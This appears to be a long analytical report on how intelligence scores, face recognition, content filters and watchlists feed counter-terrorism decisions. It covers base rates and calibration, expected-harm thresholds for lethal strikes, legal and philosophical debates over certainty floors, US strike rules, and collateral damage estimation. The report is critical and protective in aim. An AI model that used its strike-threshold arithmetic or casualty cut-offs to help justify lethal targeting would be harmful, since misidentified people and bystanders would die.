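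The science writer Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the leaked slides did not show that anyone had died because of a SKYNET score. This is a fair criticism of the headline. The slides describe a method for finding couriers, and an agency may prefer to follow a courier to his superiors rather than kill him. No strike is publicly known to have been based on the programme's scores. The error rates might be low enough for choosing whom to investigate, but a strike based on a score alone would still probably kill an innocent person.

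### What a score means

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the people it gives an 80% probability of being a target, about 80% should be targets. Many systems produce scores that cannot be read this way. A score of 80 out of 100 may mean only that someone resembles known militants more than most people do, and a commander who reads it as an 80% chance may be badly wrong.

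Calibration can also disappear when the system moves from the test to the field, because terrorists are much rarer there. Suppose engineers test the software on a set of files, half of which belong to terrorists, and 90% of the people with a certain score are terrorists. That score is then nine times as common among terrorists as among innocent people. If the same software were used in a city with 999 innocent people for every terrorist, about 9 terrorists would have that score for every 999 innocent people who had it, so fewer than 1% of the people with that score would be terrorists.

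Engineers can correct for this if they know the true base rate, but nobody knows it for terrorism. If the city had 500 targets instead of 2,000, the software in the second row of the table would have a precision of 69% instead of 90%. A careful agency would calculate its probabilities for a range of plausible base rates and use the lowest result when a life depends on the decision.

A system may be calibrated on average and still be wrong about a particular kind of person. Suppose it gives each of 100 people a 90% probability of being a target, and 90 of them are. If the other ten are the only journalists in the group, the system is wrong about every journalist at that score. To check for this, the agency needs cases whose true answer it knows. A later section explains how to prove an error rate before using a system.

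### Sources that copy one another

Analysts usually become more certain by adding evidence, which works very well when the pieces of evidence are independent. If each of three signs is 30 times as common among targets as among innocent people, someone in the city who shows one sign has about a 3% chance of being a target. Two independent signs raise the chance to 47%, and three raise it to 96%.

But if the second and third signs merely repeat the first, the chance is still 3%. Such repetition is easy to miss. An informant may sell the same story to two agencies, which then appear to confirm each other. A classifier trained on a database that records a suspicion about someone may give that person a high score. Someone who has seen the score may then find the suspect's movements on video suspicious because of it.

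Separate sensors can also mislead for the same reason. The taxi driver's phone places him at the workshop four times, and a street camera records his number plate there each time, but both devices recorded the same four fares. Together they make it more certain that he was there, but add almost no evidence that he belongs to the group. A useful test of a second source is whether an innocent explanation for the first would also explain the second. An intercepted conversation in which he discusses detonators would pass this test because driving passengers to the workshop would not explain it, provided that the voice is his and the translation is right.

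A targeting support system should therefore trace each piece of evidence to its origin and count evidence with a common origin only once. Secret services often hide where a report came from, even from their partners, and an analyst who cannot tell whether two reports are independent has to treat them as one. As a result, some real targets will stay below the threshold.

### A threshold from expected harm

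Once the agency has a trustworthy probability *p* that a person is a real target, it has to decide how high *p* must be before it acts. One approach is to compare the expected harm of acting with that of not acting. Let *B* be the harm averted by hitting a real target, *H* the harm of hitting an innocent person, and *S* the expected harm to bystanders. All three harms must be in the same unit, such as lives.

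A strike averts *B* with probability *p* and causes *H* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected harm to bystanders is *S* in either case. On average, a strike prevents more harm than it causes when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *S*.

Collecting the terms in *p* on the left gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H* + *S*, and dividing by *B* + *H* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*H* + *S*) / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose that killing a real target saves three lives on average, that killing an innocent person costs one, and that each strike kills 0.5 bystanders on average. The threshold is then 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375, so the agency could attack a man who is more likely innocent than not.

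The arithmetic is correct. Over 1,000 strikes at exactly that probability, the agency would kill 375 real targets and save 1,125 lives. It would also kill 625 misidentified people and 500 bystanders, a total of 1,125 innocent people. At any higher probability, the strikes would save more innocent lives than they took.

The threshold depends heavily on *B*. If the agency believes that each target would otherwise kill 30 people, the threshold falls below 5%. If the target is a junior member, and killing such members would save an average of one life per five strikes, *B* is 0.2 and the threshold exceeds 1, so no degree of certainty could justify the strike. *B* should include only the harm that a strike would prevent beyond what a milder action, such as an arrest, could prevent. *B* is therefore the easiest number to inflate, and the people who estimate it often want to attack.

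### How much doubt the law allows

Some military lawyers reason similarly. In a Lieber Institute commentary, the West Point legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty about a target's identity when the target is more valuable. His example is someone with digging tools beside a road, who may be about to bury a bomb or may be a farmer on the way to work. On this view, the evidence needed before shooting depends on factors such as the time available, the danger to friendly forces and the consequences of a mistake. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, oppose setting one threshold of certainty for every attack.

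Schmitt also discounts a target's value for the chance that the attack will fail, or succeed without having the desired effect. If a colleague could take over the bomb-maker's work, so that killing him has only an even chance of preventing the expected attacks, *B* falls from 3 to 1.5 and the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.6.

The law nevertheless seems to require a minimum level of certainty, however high the stakes. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant. It is hard to see how a commander could reasonably believe this of someone who is probably a civilian. In 2016 Schmitt himself, writing with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, urged the Pentagon to presume that a person was a civilian at least when "the preponderance of evidence"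 supported that conclusion.

Neither the treaties nor the manuals express the minimum certainty as a number. In a Lieber Institute commentary, Arthur van Coller surveys the manuals of more than a dozen states and finds many wordings, including "considered", "presumed" and "treated as" a civilian. He also reports that some American military lawyers objected to the Pentagon's new presumption because nobody had stated how much certainty would overcome it. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to a rule without a presumption, since soldiers would still have to know how certain they must be before firing.

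However, software needs a numerical threshold below which it treats a case as doubtful. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, suggests 80% as an example and accepts that the figure could vary with the situation, but argues that it could never be below 50%, because the uncertainty would then be greater than the certainty. A 50% minimum would rule out the strike that the formula permits at 37.5%, but it would still allow an agency to kill almost as many innocent people as targets.

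### Haque's case for a floor

Many philosophers want a higher minimum for reasons that do not depend on a treaty's wording. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best overall result. Killing one healthy person to provide organs for five others is a standard example. On this view, the formula is wrong because it treats a death the agency causes and a death it fails to prevent as equally bad. The taxi driver has done nothing to make himself a legitimate target, and he does not become one because his death might save lives.

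In *Killing in the Fog of War*, the legal scholar Haque (2012) builds a rule on this idea. He criticises what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty varies with military and humanitarian considerations. In his view, killing is worse than letting die, and killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them unintentionally. Because the Balancing Approach ignores these differences, he argues, it would in many situations permit soldiers to kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

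Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may never intentionally kill someone he believes to be a civilian, or someone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Once that minimum is met, the required certainty still varies with the harm a mistake would do, but killing an innocent person counts as worse than failing to save one. Haque concludes that, except in rare cases, a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. A soldier at a checkpoint might therefore fire on a reasonable belief as a car speeds towards him. An agency planning to kill the sleeping bomb-maker needs much better evidence, because it has more time and faces less immediate danger.

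He adds that soldiers must take whatever risks they need to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they are unwilling or unable to. They must also take further precautions, unless these would add substantially more danger for the soldiers than they removed for civilians. A drone crew that takes a closer look may directly risk losing only the aircraft or the target, so it is harder for them than for infantry to justify acting on poor evidence.

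*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) responds to this theory. It keeps a floor but bases it on the preponderance of the evidence rather than on what soldiers believe, partly because a test of belief raises conceptual and practical problems. It also rejects Haque's view that, above the floor, killing should carry more weight than letting die. It argues that the threshold already reflects the values at stake, so adding the extra weight would count it twice, and that even if the extra weight did count, it would matter little where soldiers owe special duties to protect one another.

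A test based on evidence suits software, which produces a score but has no beliefs. But a preponderance of the evidence may mean only 51% certainty, and a system that attacked at that level would kill 49 innocent people for every 51 targets. The argument that soldiers owe duties to each other is also weaker for a planned drone strike, when there may be no comrade in danger. Haque's stricter standard fits such strikes better, although "conclusive reason" doesn't give the developer a numerical threshold.

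### Lazar's case against one

The philosopher Lazar, also a deontologist, argues in *Duty and Doubt* that no probability needs special treatment. He thinks people should weigh each moral reason in proportion to the chance that it applies, and he rejects alternatives including Haque's 50:50 line.

One of his two arguments is that a rule with a probability threshold can give different answers to the same problem, depending on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1%. A 5% chance of dangerous weather is too large to ignore, but the firefighter could divide it into ten kinds, each with a probability of 0.5%, and then ignore them all.

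Lazar also argues that a special line is unnecessary. Anyone who thinks the formula permits too much killing can raise *H*, the harm assigned to killing an innocent person. With the earlier values for *B* and *S*, setting *H* at 22 produces a threshold of 90%. Lazar thinks this approach is also clearer, because the probability then reflects only the evidence and the harms reflect only what matters morally.

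Lazar has a reason for making *H* larger when the doubt is greater. In *Risky Killing* (2017), he compares two versions of a story about a demolition worker who destroys a building and kills a man trapped inside. The chance that somebody was inside was 1% in the first version and 80% in the second, where the worker had heard a voice. Lazar argues that the second killing is objectively worse because it shows more disrespect for the man and leaves his survival more dependent on luck.

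Suppose *H* rises steadily from close to 1, when the person is almost certainly a target, to 11, when he is almost certainly innocent. With *B* at 3 and *S* at 0.5, the threshold rises from 37.5% to about 66%. But if *B* is 30, it falls to about 24%, and the agency may again kill someone who is probably innocent. Lazar could reply that *H* should be higher still, or that saving 30 people can justify the risk. Haque would forbid the strike whatever the value of *B*.

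For a targeting system, the floor seems the better choice. Dividing up possibilities is less of a problem here because the law already makes the division that matters, between lawful targets and everyone else. An inspector can also check whether each person's probability was above 95%, but would find it much harder to prove that someone had exaggerated *B*. Lazar's theory allows for this, since he says that he is looking for what makes a decision right, and that this need not be a procedure people can follow in practice.

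He also guards against two misuses of a floor. First, he suggests that the relevant probability may be the one a person would have after a morally appropriate amount of research. An agency could not then excuse a mistake by citing a score of 96% if another hour of checking would have lowered it to 60%. Second, he warns that a series of choices can carry a very different risk from each choice on its own. At exactly 95% certainty, a single strike will probably hit the right person, but 100 strikes will kill about five innocent people on average, not counting bystanders.

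Lazar wants moral theory to deal with uncertainty partly because engineers are already building systems that do. If moral theory doesn't, he writes, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", meaning they would judge actions only by their outcomes. A practical design can combine the two approaches by allowing a strike only if the probability exceeds both the floor and the formula's threshold. The floor protects a probable civilian when the stakes are high, and the formula prevents a strike on a confirmed target when the strike would achieve too little or endanger too many bystanders.

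### The American "near certainty" standard

The United States set a high minimum level of certainty in 2013, when President Obama adopted guidance for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". A strike required near certainty both that an approved target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, though the guidance did not define "near certainty" as a percentage. The first requirement helps protect people who might be misidentified, and the second helps protect bystanders. The policy went beyond what American lawyers thought the law of war required, so a later president could change it.

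Some earlier procedures dealt with the quality of the evidence. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, citing a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, describes a process that required approval from seven decision-makers, including the president. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and there could be no contradictory intelligence. The last condition is valuable because people who want to confirm a suspicion tend to discount evidence against it.

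The standard has changed with each administration:

| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty that civilians will be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, first term | Looser standard | Near certainty |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2025 | Lower threshold for strikes; exact wording unclear | Unclear |

The first Trump rules thus weakened the protection for misidentified people but kept the one for bystanders. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* called the rules far better than might have been expected, whereas *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*, from the American civil liberties group ACLU, said they cast aside any meaningful constraint.

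Exemptions mattered as much as the wording. Obama's rules did not cover the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and his administration exempted parts of Libya. In March 2017 President Trump declared Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International said in Democracy Now!'s *The Hidden U.S. Air War in Somalia* that this lowered the standard there from near certainty to "reasonable certainty" that no civilians were present. Amnesty found that five strikes had killed 14 civilians. The American military replied that none of its strikes in Somalia had killed or injured civilians.

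Castner also explained how such a disagreement can arise. If video leads analysts to believe before a strike that someone is a militant, that person will probably still look like one on the video afterwards. A review that relies on the original evidence adds no new evidence, so the agency never learns how often its "certainty" is wrong.

A strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous" even as early reports suggested that civilians had died. The near-certainty rule did not apply to this strike. However, according to Just Security, military investigations of it and an earlier strike in Syria found chronic problems with confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. Stricter wording in the rules would not by itself have corrected this bias.

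President Biden's 2022 memorandum restored both halves of the standard. Kokotakis (2023) reports that it applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria and required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive of February 2025 widened the range of permitted targets and loosened central control over strikes. *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports one argument for the change, that it would allow faster responses to time-sensitive targets. A target who escapes during a review may go on to kill people. A defence official told CBS News that the new approach could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. CBS could not establish whether the rules on independent and contradictory intelligence were still in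 force.

Reporting in 2026 suggests that the rules have continued to loosen. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force. Sterman (2026), in *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*, describes reports of renewed drone strikes that officials deny. Outsiders can hardly judge what standard of certainty governed a strike that the government does not acknowledge. According to Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, the military has admitted its biggest incidents of civilian harm in years but has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Attributing these incidents to a lower standard of certainty would require knowing how each one happened.

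In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (November 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. One question worth asking is what probability the software's developers use for "near certainty", if they use the phrase at all. A 95% standard would be demanding. In the city of 2,000,000 people, a list containing 1,800 real targets could include no more than about 95 innocent people, so the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in every 21,000.

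## Choosing between watching, blocking, arresting and striking

An agency can still use flags from software that falls short of near certainty, provided the actions it takes on them are reversible. An action is reversible if the agency can stop the harm and repair most of it after discovering a mistake. An analyst who opens the taxi driver's file can close it again, and an officer who arrests him can release him, though he may already have spent a night in custody. Nobody can undo a strike on his taxi. The same flag may therefore justify a closer look, but it can never justify force by itself.

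Most actions are only partly reversible. The harm to a misidentified person consists of an immediate harm, *F*, and a daily harm, *r*, which builds up over the *T* days before the agency corrects its mistake:

total harm = *F* + *rT*.

When a strike kills an innocent person, *F* is a life, and correcting the mistake quickly doesn't reduce it. For a frozen bank account, *F* is small, but *rT* can grow large enough to ruin a family if the mistake lasts for years. Notifying the person, setting expiry dates and allowing appeals all reduce this harm by shortening *T*. Without them, a mild measure can do more harm than an arrest that a court reviews within two days.

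### One list, six actions

In the city of 2,000,000 people, the software flagged 21,780, of whom 19,980 were innocent. That is about eleven innocent people for each real target, so any measure applied to the whole list must do more good against one target than harm to eleven innocent people.

Observation passes this test most easily. At an hour per file, about 14 analysts could review the whole list in a year. The innocent people on it would lose some privacy, and most would never know. Following everyone in person is impractical because round-the-clock surveillance takes 20 officers per person, so the agency would need 435,600 officers.

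A short police check delays an innocent person by perhaps five minutes and causes some embarrassment. But if the names stay on the list and officers stop each person once a week, innocent people will face more than a million stops a year.

A travel ban would keep all 19,980 innocent people off aircraft, and some would miss a funeral, a job or an operation. Freezing their accounts would hurt more of them, and sooner, because they need those accounts to receive wages and pay for rent and medicine. If each of them supports two others, nearly 40,000 more people would lose income.

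Arresting everyone on the list and holding them for two days would put innocent people in cells for a total of 109 years. Striking everyone on the list would kill 19,980 misidentified people along with 1,800 targets, not counting bystanders. No agency would strike the whole list at once, but each strike on one person from it without further checks would carry the same odds of killing the wrong person.

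Starting with the mildest action also improves the evidence for the next one. Suppose reading the files clears 95% of the innocent people but wrongly clears 10% of the targets. Further inquiries then clear 90% of the remaining innocent people and wrongly clear another 10% of the targets.

| Stage | Targets left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flag | 1,800 | 19,980 | 8% |
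| Analyst reads the file | 1,620 | 999 | 62% |
| Further inquiries | 1,458 | 100 | 94% |

The final list might support arrests, but it still contains 100 innocent people, and the checks have dropped 342 real targets. An analyst who only rereads the phone records behind the score will clear few people.

### Face recognition

Live face recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist and alerts an officer when two look similar enough. This is easier than finding unknown terrorists, because the police have already decided whom to look for.

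London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests this way between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, and no false alert led to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a slightly different annual figure of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces. At that false positive rate, about one in 250,000, the system would wrongly flag about eight people in the city of 2,000,000.

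Trials elsewhere have also had low false positive rates. Cameras in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine wrong alerts, each of which a person reviewed, according to *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells the technology. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false positive rate was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but precision was zero. The published alert counts do not measure recall, so they cannot be used to determine whether nobody on the watchlist walked past or the system missed them.

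A match is also only as reliable as the watchlist. Of the people arrested in London, the courts wanted 549 and the force itself wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. More than half of the cases had therefore involved someone outside the police. A list of suspected terrorists may rest on intelligence that no court has seen. If the taxi driver is on it, a correct match confirms his identity but doesn't show that he belongs on the list.

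Even a short stop can harm an innocent person. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, who worked to prevent knife crime, after a false alert. They held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identity documents. He had to prove that the machine was wrong. Thompson later joined a legal challenge against the Metropolitan Police, which the police won.

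Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were black. Ten is a small number, but even if 40% of the people walking past had been black, chance alone would produce a result this uneven only about once in 80 times. The software may be less accurate for black faces. The watchlist may also contain many black people, in which case more black passers-by would resemble someone on it. A fair test would need to measure the software's accuracy by race and the racial makeup of the watchlist.

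Police can also search for a face after an event by comparing a picture from the scene with stored photographs. This can be more dangerous, because the software may return several possible matches and the offender may not be among them. In November 2026 the British police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know such results were intelligence, not evidence, and that some had made too few further inquiries before acting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so searches could still include those people.

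The same confusion led to wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police treated possible matches as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads. A simple safeguard is to forbid an arrest unless at least one piece of evidence would still connect the suspect to the offence if the face match were wrong.

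### Removing terrorist content

Online platforms find copies of known terrorist images and videos by comparing each upload's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a database of hashes from known material. This method identifies copies well but cannot determine why someone posted them. A video of an execution has the same hash whether a terrorist uploads it as propaganda or a journalist uploads it as evidence. Companies also share hashes, so one mistaken entry can lead several platforms to remove a lawful file.

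Platforms use classifiers to find new material. These make more mistakes with text and speech than with images because they miss context such as sarcasm or a historical reference, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) from FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. A model that reacts to a group's name may flag a news report about the Taliban's return to power. Some of the 62 experts the agency interviewed said platforms had removed news reports and suspended people for discussing current politics. During events such as protests, some platforms remove everything the software suspects and have a person review it up to 24 hours later, when the event may be over.

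Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. One official told FRA, "we cannot know how much legitimate content is taken down". In the first half of 2025, platforms reported more than 10 billion moderation decisions of every kind to an EU database, and over half were fully automated. Even if only one in 1,000 of those automated decisions was wrong, platforms made more than five million mistakes in six months.

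EU law adds pressure to remove material quickly, and a company can be fined for removing too little but faces no penalty for removing too much. Since 2022, national authorities have been able to order a company to take down terrorist content within one hour. A company that has never received an order first gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure. FRA explains that the company can point out an obvious error or a technical problem, but must otherwise remove the content before disputing the order. After two orders in a year, authorities can require the company to strengthen its defences against terrorist content.

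In 2019 a terrorist in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his attack on two mosques, and the footage later inspired other attackers. Experts from every group in the study accepted that platforms must remove such footage quickly. Some doubted that everything the law covers, including the "glorification" of terrorism, is as urgent. A political speech that may or may not glorify terrorism can usually wait until someone who speaks the language has reviewed it.

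Authorities issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). They also sent almost 190,000 referrals, which ask a company to check content against its own rules. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that German federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, about half as many as the year before, while their referrals rose rapidly.

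The shift matters because the law's safeguards, including a statement of reasons and a right to have content restored, apply to orders but not to referrals. The safeguards therefore cover fewer than 2% of these requests. Companies removed content after 92% of the orders, but this does not show that the orders were correct.

Few people have used the existing safeguards. FRA found no court challenge to a removal order by the end of 2024. An authority in the company's home country may review an order from abroad, but the officials interviewed knew of no case in which a reviewer had cancelled one. One reviewer admitted, "I don't always open the file to see the content." The orders may all have been correct, but some users may never have learned why their posts disappeared. Authorities can temporarily forbid a company to tell them why, to protect an investigation, and a few interviewees said this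 was regular practice.

Complaining to the platform may not help either. Some platforms use the same software to judge the complaint, and some close an appeal if nobody has handled it within 48 hours. A platform may also block the account the user needs for filing a complaint.

About 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system by March 2025 concerned jihadist content and 13% concerned right-wing content, according to FRA. This partly reflects the threat, but officials also rely on lists of banned groups, most of which are jihadist. Arabic posts are also hard to judge out of context, and dialects differ. FRA concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers run a higher risk of losing lawful posts, while right-wing terrorist material gets too little attention. Shifting some effort from jihadist to right-wing content would therefore help both innocent people and the police.

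Removal can also destroy evidence of war crimes. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying heavily on execution videos from social media. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 online items cited in its reports and found that 11% had disappeared, though not all because of rules on terrorism. A platform can avoid most of this loss by hiding a file from the public and keeping a copy. The EU law requires companies to keep removed material for six months, but war-crimes investigations often take years.

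### Travel bans and frozen accounts

A watchlist can harm innocent people when software matches the wrong person to an entry or when the entry itself is wrong. TransUnion, an American credit agency, compared only first and last names with the US Treasury's list of terrorists and other sanctioned people. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of a false match. The files of 8,185 people contained such misleading alerts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages. Comparing dates of birth as well would have prevented many of these errors at little cost.

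An FBI agent mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American no-fly list when he misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. Better matching would not have helped her, because the list itself was wrong. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The government resisted her lawsuit for years, and a judge did not order it to correct its records until 2014. Almost all of the harm came from the delay in correcting the mistake.

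Watchlists can also omit people who belong on them and keep people who don't. In 2009 the US Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of FBI terrorism cases and found that the bureau had failed to list 15% of the suspects it should have listed and had removed people late in 72% of the closed cases. Removing people promptly once their cases close would do little harm to security, because investigators have finished with them.

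Financial sanctions can last even longer. The United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008, the EU's highest court ruled that the EU had violated his rights, partly because it had not told him the evidence against him. The UN did not remove him until 2012. He had been listed for eleven years, longer than many prison sentences, although no court had convicted him of terrorism. In 2013, the EU court found that no evidence supported any of the reasons for listing him.

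American travellers can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for redress. The department has said that about 98% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. Many of them have names similar to a listed name or were delayed for unrelated reasons. Until 2015, the process was of little use to people who were on the list, because the government would not confirm that they were. It then began to tell American citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the no-fly list and, in some cases, why.

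An agency can also try to avoid a ruling by taking the person who complains off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American, sued over his placement on the no-fly list. He said that FBI agents had offered to take him off it if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 and argued that the case was over. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same reasons.

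Secrecy is often necessary at first, since notifying a real terrorist would reveal what the agency knows. But a person who does not know the accusation cannot offer an innocent explanation, such as that he was driving passengers to the workshop. One compromise is to give him the gist of the case and let a security-cleared lawyer challenge the secret evidence before a judge. This is much better than a form letter but weaker than an ordinary trial, because the lawyer usually cannot discuss that evidence with him.

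### When milder measures are not enough

Watching a suspect does not stop an attack. Khuram Butt was under active investigation by MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, when he led the London Bridge attack that killed eight people in June 2017. An agency that waits for better evidence also exposes the public to risk, and people killed during the wait are as innocent as the taxi driver.

Milder measures can also warn a suspect. If the bomb-maker finds his account frozen, he may change his phone, move his workshop or bring an attack forward. FRA notes that even deleting a post can spoil an investigation in another country, so Europol's system lets states check for such conflicts before they order a removal. Agencies may therefore prefer to watch a suspect in secret and then arrest him without warning.

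Sometimes police cannot reach a suspect because the suspect's group controls the area or the local government protects the group. Besides near certainty, the American strike guidance of 2013 required an assessment that capture was not feasible, that the local authorities could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. These conditions make a strike the last option, but officials may come to call a capture "not feasible" when it is only inconvenient. A written record of each option and the reason for rejecting it would help a later reviewer tell the difference.

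Capturing someone can also kill more people than a strike would. In a chapter of *Counter-Terrorism*, edited by Miller, Henschke and Feltes (2021), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that a targeted killing may be morally preferable if the only other way to reach someone is a long and bloody ground operation. He adds that commanders must count the risk to their own soldiers, who have not agreed to die needlessly. He also considers what each choice signals, since gentle treatment may embolden a group and a killing may win it recruits.

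The comparison with a ground battle is fair if the agency has identified the right person. When an arrest would be difficult, that is a reason to consider striking a confirmed target, but it is not evidence that the agency has the right person. If the evidence is weak and nobody can arrest the suspect, the agency should keep watching, warn likely victims and guard the places the suspect might attack.

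### Matching each action to its evidence

The table below is illustrative and does not state the law. Except in the row on posts, each percentage is the minimum probability that this particular person meets the agency's definition. Every action must also meet its own legal test. In an emergency, police could stop or briefly detain someone on weaker evidence, because they can release them later but cannot undo an attack. That exception would not cover a planned strike.

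| Action | Minimum certainty | Approval | Duration | Appeal or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 5% | Analyst | 30 days | Inspector checks a sample of files |
| Secret surveillance | 20% | Judge | 90 days, renewable on new evidence | Independent body; notice afterwards where safe |
| Short police check | 20% | Officer who has compared the evidence | 10 minutes | Complaint; mistaken entry corrected the same day |
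| Remove a post | 80% that it is terrorist content | Reviewer who knows the language | Until appeal succeeds; copy kept for 5 years | Different human reviewer within 48 hours |
| Travel ban | 40% | Judge | 90 days, renewable on new evidence | Hearing within 7 days; urgent trips considered at once |
| Account freeze | 50% | Judge | 30 days, with living costs exempt | Hearing within 7 days; compensation for mistakes |
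| Arrest | 60% | Judge, or senior officer in an emergency | 48 hours before a court hearing | Court hearing with a lawyer |
| Strike, in armed conflict only | 95% | Named commander, after legal advice | Permission lapses after 24 hours or when doubt arises | No remedy for the dead; independent inquiry and compensation for families |

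## Estimating how many bystanders would be harmed

Suppose the agency is 95% certain that the man asleep on the top floor is the bomb-maker, and nobody can arrest him. Before striking the building, it still has to forecast the harm to his children and the family downstairs. Commanders use this forecast, called the collateral damage estimate, to decide whether to attack, how to attack and who has to approve it.

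### How armed forces build an estimate

The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified version. Analysts first confirm that someone has identified the target. According to the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

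Analysts then look for protected people and places near the target, including ordinary homes and shops. Armed forces keep no-strike lists of sites such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious buildings.

Analysts next estimate how many people will be in the building. Unless they know its routine, they assume a typical number for that kind of building and time of day. A block of flats is fullest at night and an office during the day, while a stadium may be empty all week and then hold thousands. If observers have watched the building, analysts use their figures instead.

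If bystanders are in danger, analysts look for a less harmful way to achieve the same aim, such as using a different weapon or striking at a different hour. Sometimes a short wait is enough. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (2025), the retired general Houston Cantwell recalls flying over an Afghan town in 2010 while fighters in its buildings shot at an American convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he feared for the people around them, and the gunfire was doing little damage. He and his wingman held back, and the soldiers in the convoy bore the risk for 15 minutes until a more suitable aircraft destroyed the firing positions.

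If the danger remains, analysts estimate the number of civilian casualties, which helps determine who may approve the strike. The instruction calls such estimates "perishable". For example, an estimate made in the afternoon is wrong if relatives arrive at the bomb-maker's building after supper. The instruction also forbids anyone to present such estimates as a precise "casualty count".

The instruction also says that the method should not be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. French doctrine, published by the joint military centre CICDE (2014), likewise describes estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than a framework to restrict them.

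### The casualty cut-off

A casualty cut-off is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander must get higher approval or call off the strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the American version grew out of a missed chance to kill Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. On 7 October 2001, a drone crew watched Omar walk to his car with four other people. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer said nobody could prove it and blocked the strike. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

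Commanders then wanted a number fixed in advance. With a cut-off of six, Gersten explained, a general who saw four possible civilians could go ahead with the strike and tell the lawyers to stand down. On this account, the cut-off began as a way to permit strikes. It also let a commander strike without deciding whether the four people were civilians.

Reported values have varied widely. Those for Gaza come from a New York Times investigation, which AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* and ThePrint summarise.

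| Campaign or target | Reported cut-off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | 0 for most targets until 2016; 14 or 15 on request | Defense Daily |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | 20 for strikes approved by mid-ranking officers | AAP |
| Gaza, on a few occasions | As many as 100, with approval from the high command | ThePrint |

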